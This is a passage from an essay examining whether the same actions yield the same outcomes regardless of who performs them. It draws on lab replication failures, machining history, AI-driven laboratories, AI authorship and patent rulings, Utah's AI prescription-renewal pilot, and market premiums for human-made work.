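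The missing content was tiny by Shannon's measure. Suppose the protocol left 500 things unstated and scientists could tell eight stirring speeds apart. Naming the right variable and speed would take about 12 bits, less than two letters take up in an ordinary computer file. The number of missing bits is therefore a poor guide to how much trouble an omission causes or how long it takes to find.

A stirring speed is easy to write down, so this case also supports the reply that unwritten knowledge is information. Noticing the difference in stirring was harder. A scientist involved in a project to replicate cancer studies commented below the Scholarly Kitchen article that an independent laboratory would have spotted it at once by comparing protocols. Another reader answered that the two groups hadn't been able to find it in their written protocols and saw it only when they did the experiment side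 by side. The second reader's account fits the year-long search better. David Crotty, who wrote the article, adds that stirring was one of the simplest steps, and that the more complicated steps were more obvious places to look.

A publisher of video protocols argued in the same discussion that video could easily have documented the difference. Crotty doubted that anyone would have filmed the stirring, because a video of a long experiment leaves out the generic parts. A camera running all day would record it, but someone would still have to notice it in hours of film. A program comparing both recordings with the results might find it faster than people did, if it had enough experiments to compare.

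Written instructions can leave out details of materials as well as skill. Crotty knew of at least two laboratories that moved to new universities and could no longer reproduce their own results, because of minute differences in the local water. Several other laboratories disagreed for nearly a year because batches of collagen from the same supplier varied. The scientists who moved kept their skills, so tacit knowledge can't explain their failure. Growiec's formula leaves out raw materials because they are cheap, but a material as cheap as water can change the outcome of identical actions.

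Researchers can find such causes by exchanging one part of the process at a time. *Morphological profiling data resource enables prediction of chemical compound properties* describes four sites that got different images from the same type of cell test. The researchers circulated a finished, stained plate to check the microscopes, then sent every site ready-made plates of the chemicals. Neither step made the results more alike, which left cell culture and staining as the likely causes. The researchers then supplied the cells, serum and dyes from one place. This is Autor's first method, in which people control the surroundings so that a skill is no longer needed.

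Written instructions have limits when the material varies naturally. The Transmitter's *Reproducibility is a team sport* describes a collaboration in which laboratories used identical instruments and the same coordinates to place electrodes in mouse brains. Some electrodes missed their targets completely, because mouse brains vary in size and experimenters had shifted some electrodes to avoid blood vessels. After the researchers discarded the misplaced ones, a program trained to guess which laboratory the data came from could not. More detailed coordinates wouldn't have achieved this, because someone had to check where each electrode had ended up.

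Even skilled people need time with a protocol from their own laboratory. In *The risks of the replication drive*, Bissell (2013) wrote that members of her group often need months, if not a year, to repeat some of the group's own experiments. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists replicating studies and found that they also had to consider what makes two experiments, or two results, the same. Anyone who wants to test Growiec's claim on a real job has to decide what makes two sets of instructions the same.

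### Recorded movements and computed ones

The historian David Noble describes in *Forces of Production* (1984) how factory engineers in the late 1940s tried to capture a skill without putting it into words. In the record-playback method, which General Electric and others developed, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat them. The machinist never had to explain anything, and the recording captured habits he might not have known he had.

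Numerical control, the rival method, started from the drawing. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, used punched-card calculators to compute closely spaced points along a curve. At first, workers read the numbers aloud and turned the machine's wheels by hand to reach each point. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funded by the US Air Force, then built a milling machine that read its instructions from punched tape, and demonstrated it in 1952. The coordinates worked whether a person or a motor moved the cutter, much as AlphaGo's moves worked when a person placed the stones.

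Noble argues that numerical control won less because of efficiency than because of power. With record-playback, the machinist made the program, while numerical control let managers move that work to an office. But managers also had technical reasons to prefer numerical control. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that a machinist could hardly have cut by hand, so there would have been no good performance to record. Changing the design of a recorded part could also mean having the machinist make it again.

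Record-playback and numerical control suggest different answers to the embodiment objection. At least some of a machinist's skill survives removal from his body, since a record-playback tape produces the same part if the blank, the tool and the machine are the same. With numerical control, a firm may not need to extract the skill at all, because a calculation can replace it, as lorries replaced horses.

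A tape of one performance still captures much less than a skill. A machinist who hears the cutter start to chatter slows it down, but the tape keeps running it at the recorded speed. A recording stores a list of actions $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T$, whereas a skill is a rule $a = \pi(s)$ that gives an action for every situation $s$ the worker might meet. A single recording reveals the rule only for the situations that arose that day. Numerical control had the same weakness, and Noble describes how operators had to step in when a tape was wrong or the metal didn't behave as the programmer expected.

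Playback worked well where situations varied little. From the late 1960s, the Norwegian firm Trallfa sold robots that learned to spray paint when a painter guided the arm through the job. For more variable work, engineers now train programs on many recordings, as with the surgical program that learned from operations on pig tissue. The difficulty is that a small error can take the program into a situation that no recording covers, where it is likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a program errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations its teacher visited, the extra cost over $T$ steps can grow as fast as:

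$$\varepsilon\,T^2$$

At one error per 1,000 steps, a program that recovers immediately makes an average of 0.1 errors in a 100-step job. For a program that never recovers, the upper bound on that average is 10. A common remedy is to let the program make mistakes and ask the expert what to do next, which adds the missing situations to the data. So the reply is reasonably convincing for movement, but "recording the skill" has to include recording how the expert recovers from mistakes.

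### Robotic laboratories and novices with a chatbot

AI systems can now write the instructions for some experiments that robots carry out. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated biology laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Robots tested them in six rounds, and the model used each round's results to plan the next. By the companies' own account, this cut the cost of producing the protein by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier method. The result covers one protein and one kind of reaction.

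A robot can't set anything "in the usual way" unless an engineer has already programmed what the usual way is. Before the robots ran GPT-5's designs, software screened out experiments that looked sensible on paper but that the equipment couldn't perform. The laboratory needed less tacit knowledge during the experiments because people had built so much of it into the equipment beforehand. People also still prepared and loaded materials. Within those limits, the model found improvements from data without anyone first putting an expert's intuition into words, as the reply predicts.

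In another test, reported by OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio in December 2025, people and a robot each carried out a routine molecular-biology procedure with improvements proposed by GPT-5. The improvements helped in both cases, but the robot's yields were lower. The written protocol evidently left out some of what the trained people were doing, though the robot's equipment may account for some of the gap.

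*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Only 5.2 per cent of the group with language models completed the core series of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

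Too few people finished for the trial to detect a modest effect on completion, and language models have improved since mid-2025. Still, the result looks much like the TEA laser case. A language model can answer any question the novice thinks of, but, as with the informants who had all the particulars but had never built a laser, the novice may not think of the right question. Collins's visitors overcame this by watching someone work and by having an expert watch them. A program that follows a novice's hands through a camera could do some of that too, and might point out a badly placed capacitor without being asked.

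## Law and markets: where human origin is part of what is bought or required

Who issues an instruction or makes a product can change its legal effect or its price, even when the physical result is the same. A pharmacist can't lawfully fill a prescription from someone with no right to prescribe, even if it contains everything the pharmacist needs. Some people will pay more for a bowl once they learn that a potter made it.

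### Authorship and copyright

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he described it on the form as "Created autonomously by machine" and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture. If Thaler had painted the same picture himself, he would have held the copyright for life, and his heirs for another 70 years.

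The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" but doesn't define an author, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. The judges relied on other parts of the Act, which tie the length of copyright to the author's death and mention the author's heirs, nationality and signature, none of which a program has. They concluded that a work must "be authored in the first instance by a human being", as quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

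On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which ended the case. Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question* stresses that the denial was not a ruling on the merits, so the Court could still decide the question in another case.

Copyright depended on origin long before machine authorship was an issue. In 1936 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that if someone who had never read Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" happened to compose the same poem, that person would be an author and could copyright it, although anyone could still copy Keats's version. Two texts with the same information content can therefore have different legal status even when people wrote both.

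Copyright may require only a small amount of human work. The Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report that typing prompts doesn't normally make someone the author of the resulting picture. But people can claim copyright in the parts they changed themselves, or in the way they selected and arranged a program's pictures. The Office also relies largely on what applicants tell it. Thaler listed a machine as the author. An applicant who falsely listed himself might well have obtained a registration, at least until someone challenged it in court.

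The rule differs in other countries. Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a computer-generated work with no human author can have copyright for 50 years, and the copyright belongs to whoever made the arrangements for creating it. The same image can therefore be under copyright in Britain but not in the United States, regardless of its quality. The British government has consulted on abolishing this protection for computer-generated works.

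### Inventorship and patents

Thaler also sought patents for a food container and a flashing light, naming another of his programs, DABUS, as the inventor. The US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that this means a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in December 2023. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves one. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says the March 2026 copyright decision ends, for now, Thaler's attempts to get legal protection for what his programs make.

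These rulings still allow people to patent inventions they made with AI's help. In guidance issued in November 2025, the US patent office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires that a person conceive the invention. A chemist who works out a new molecule with a program's help can qualify, but she may not if the program supplied the finished formula and she merely recognized that it was useful.

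The molecule would treat the same disease either way, but without a patent, patients might never receive it. A company may not pay for clinical trials if competitors can copy the drug as soon as regulators approve it. The company therefore has a strong reason to exaggerate the chemist's part, and a patent examiner would find the exaggeration hard to detect.

### Authority to prescribe

Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. Like the label on medical advice in the experiments described earlier, a licence provides information about the source. It shows that the prescriber has passed examinations, which the pharmacist couldn't check for every patient. It also lets the state discipline the prescriber if the prescription does harm. The rule excludes most people as well as all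 machines, however accurate a machine may be.

In January 2026 Utah began to test letting an AI program renew existing prescriptions, under a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A state can't set aside a federal statute, so the trial also depends on the agency not intervening.

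*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a plan to let an AI program renew prescriptions. A patient answers the program's questions, and if nothing looks wrong, the program sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy for a $4 fee. The plan covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the program handles renewals in that class on its own.

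The trial has been more cautious in practice. About three months in, a status report in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the program was in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorize every request. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the five-month results, and physicians reviewed those cases too. The table converts the article's percentages into cases per 100 requests.

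| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Program recommended renewal** | 66 | 6 (wanted more information first) |
| **Program passed the case to a physician** | 19 | 9 (thought this overcautious) |

The program and the physicians agreed in about 85 cases out of 100. The six cases in the top right matter most for safety, because a program working alone would have renewed those prescriptions. The figures don't measure whether any patient would have been harmed. They may also make the program look better than it is, since the physicians judged from information it had gathered.

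Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the trial in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). TechTarget reports that the board argued a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions. That objection concerns the coverage condition, so evidence that the program is accurate could resolve it. The health law scholar Michelle Mello also objected that the contract leaves it unclear how far Doctronic is accountable for patients' injuries, a problem that greater accuracy would not resolve.

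As of October 2026, a program can legally renew prescriptions only under a temporary waiver for one company, Doctronic, in one state. But a legal requirement for a human can be lifted quickly. Doctronic's renewals became lawful once officials signed an agreement, and the program did not have to improve first. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would go further and let an AI system count as a practitioner if a state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration approved it.

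### What people pay for a human label

Buyers can care about human origin even when the law doesn't require it. In an April 2026 survey, *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Respondents didn't have to pay anything, however, and experiments with real money give less consistent results.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half believed the acclaimed author Jason Brown had written it, and the rest knew it came from AI. Participants then stated the most they would pay, out of a 50-cent bonus, to read the ending. A computer drew a random price, and anyone whose limit was at least that high paid it and read the ending. Under this rule, people do best by stating their true limit.

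Readers who knew the story was AI-written rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but offered only 0.2 cents (about 1 per cent) less. They were willing to do almost exactly as much typing work in exchange for the ending. Abel and Johnson could rule out a drop in willingness to pay of more than 0.18 standard deviations. Even the 36.6 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing offered no less when they thought AI had written the story, although they rated it half a standard deviation lower.

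The human label included a well-known name, which should have widened the gap. But participants were already halfway through the story, and curiosity about the ending may have outweighed scruples about its author. They also saw only one label. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports a clear preference for human art when 102 people chose between two works, but conflicting results when 250 people rated works on a scale. Shoppers often compare products, so an experiment with a single label may miss some of the premium.

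Auctions of art prints have also produced mixed results. *No Silver Lining: Consumer Indifference Between Human and AI Production* (2025), by Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker, found indifference in a laboratory auction. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) sets out a larger test with prints and mugs that carry short poems. Bidders compete in groups of four with £12 each, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it is again best to bid what the item is worth to you. The plan is for about 250 people per experimental group, enough to reliably detect a gap of roughly 58 pence. This time the researchers predicted lower bids for AI's work. Their July 2026 working paper is titled *A Silver Lining?*, so indifference may not be their final conclusion.

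In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes auctions he ran with Graelin Mandel that suggest one reason people pay more for human-made art. Telling bidders that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44 per cent if it was human-made, but by only 21 per cent if it was AI-made. Bidders seem to have assumed that a program could always make another. If so, they were paying partly for rarity, which human origin happens to guarantee.

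Machine origin can be rare too. In November 2024 Sotheby's auctioned a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da for $1.08 million. The buyer presumably wanted the portrait because a robot had made it, and a copy by a human would have been worth very little.

### Ordinary purchases

Most pictures are not collectors' items. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a large marketplace for stock images, the generic pictures that companies buy for websites and brochures. In December 2022 the marketplace began letting artists sell AI-generated images. It required a label on each one and barred AI images from some categories, so researchers could compare categories with and without them. Fortune (2026) reports that buyers gravitated towards the AI images. Buyers could see from the labels which images were AI-generated, so any premium for human origin was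 too small to outweigh the AI images' other attractions, such as variety.

Human artists can also lose attention even when nothing is sold. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examined Pixiv, a website for anime and manga art, after the launch of an image generator. Illustrators posted less, and viewers bookmarked their work less often. Comic artists were less affected, which the paper attributes to the need for images that match from one panel to the next. Their protection may not last, because it depends on the generator's difficulty in producing matching images.

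The premium is easier to see where buyers want a contest or a performance. Programs have beaten world chess champions since 1997, and a free one on a phone now plays better than any person. The 2024 world championship match still had a prize fund of $2.5 million, because spectators and sponsors want to know which person will win. The 1990 match had a fund of $3 million, or about $7 million in 2024 money, so the prizes are no evidence that demand for human chess grows once machines play better.

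Concert tickets are a similar example. Taylor Swift's production company reported ticket sales of about $2.08 billion from 10.2 million spectators for her 2023–24 tour, an average of roughly $204 each, when a month of unlimited recorded music cost about $12. But another singer could not have replaced her, so her fans were paying for one particular person rather than for human origin in general. Audiences in London have also bought tickets since 2022 to watch digital versions of the group ABBA, although a live band accompanies them.

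Imas's example from everyday service is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and later decided this was a mistake. The company is hiring more baristas, and its chief executive says details such as handwritten notes on cups help persuade customers to stay. But he also mentions better seats and ceramic cups, and extra staff may simply shorten the queue. Without comparable cafés that differ only in their staff, nobody can say how much of the price of a coffee customers pay for being served by a person.

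### Could the premium keep people in work?

Imas argues that human work could stay valuable even if machines can produce everything. As machines make goods cheaper, people become richer and spend a growing share of their income on things whose value depends on a person's involvement. He calls the businesses that supply them the "relational sector", which includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art.

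The argument relies on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by one per cent. If it stays constant at $\eta$, the share of income that people spend on the relational sector changes as follows:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \left(\frac{\text{new income}}{\text{old income}}\right)^{\eta - 1}$$

As an invented example, suppose the sector starts with 10 per cent of spending and $\eta$ is 1.5. If incomes rise tenfold, its share rises to about 32 per cent. Imas thinks the elasticity is above one because people partly want what others can't have, and he considers this desire hard to satisfy. In experiments, he and Kristof Madarasz found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others would be excluded from it. Imas also cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75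 per cent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices.

He claims only that workers' share of total income won't fall to zero, not that it must rise. Even this weaker claim contradicts what Growiec expects under full automation.

Nearly 50 million Americans work in the relational jobs that Imas lists, but many of these jobs may exist because machines can't yet do the work. Parents who send a child to a human teacher today have few good alternatives, so we can't infer much from their choice about what they would pay for a human teacher if they had a good alternative. Some people already prefer a machine when given the choice, as did the 78 per cent of job applicants who picked the AI interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment.

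The economist Philip Trammell, commenting on Imas's essay, objects that its argument assumes a fixed range of goods. The rich seem to have spent more than the poor on artisanal goods since the Dark Ages, he writes, and people are now hundreds of times richer. Yet the share of spending that goes to human performers, for example, is still close to zero. He thinks this is mostly because inventors kept creating other things to buy. If AI speeds up invention, new machine-made goods could absorb the extra income again. This is the most serious difficulty for Imas, because comparing rich and poor households at one date can't show what people will want once the range of goods has changed.

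### A premium in euros

Even a lasting premium might not support a living wage. Suppose a buyer would pay €30 for a machine-made teapot and €39 for one by a potter. If machine-made teapots cost €30, the potter can charge up to €39. If automation cuts their price to €3, she can charge only €12, because the buyer values her involvement at €9 and can get everything else for €3. To keep charging €39, she would need buyers who value her involvement at €36 or more.

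Buyers' preference for human work therefore raises the limit that the machine's cost sets on a worker's pay, but only by the premium they will pay. Richer buyers may well pay a larger premium, as Imas expects, but in this example the premium would have to quadruple to keep the potter's price unchanged.

She also has to convince buyers that she made the teapot. Suppose they can't tell, and a fraction $q$ of the teapots with a "handmade" label really are. A buyer who cares only about the average will then pay:

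$$3 + 9q \text{ euros}$$

If the potter needs at least €10 per teapot, she can stay in business only while $q$ is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. Once false labels exceed 22 per cent, honest potters begin to leave, which lowers $q$ further and drives out the rest. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, with second-hand cars as his example.

People can be mistaken about a work's origin even when there is no fraud. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds that people who love an AI-generated artwork tend to think a human made it. Some machine-made work may therefore already be earning the premium meant for human work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that the premium needs a system for verifying human origin. Such checks cost money, which a potter could only pay out of her €9. Work done in front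 of the customer needs much less checking, so a premium for nurses or waiters should be more secure than one for illustrators.

### Which outcome counts?

These cases are all consistent with the same-outcome claim if the outcome is the physical product. A drug works the same whoever prescribed it, and a print looks the same whoever designed it. This is a natural reading of Growiec's claim, since he starts from physics.

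Economists measure output by adding up teapots, concerts and prescriptions at the prices people pay, not in physical units, and Growiec and colleagues matched their model to American GDP. If a buyer pays €12 for a teapot made by a person and €3 for an identical one made by a machine, the first adds four times as much to GDP. On that measure, the same actions can have different outcomes because of who performed them, so the claim is false wherever buyers pay for human origin. It is also false where human origin has legal effects that change what a product can earn.

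Better machines can't remove these exceptions, because the exceptions depend on a person having done the work. Legislators could remove the legal ones, as Utah's officials temporarily did for one program. People's preference for human work could weaken as they grow up with machine-made pictures, or strengthen as human-made ones become rarer. One-off auctions can't show which will happen.

The exceptions also differ widely in how much work they preserve. If a physician needs one minute to authorize a program's renewal, she can authorize more than 400 in a seven-hour day, so a law requiring her signature could still leave work for very few physicians. But a patient who wants a person at the bedside for an hour needs an hour of someone's time, however good machines become.
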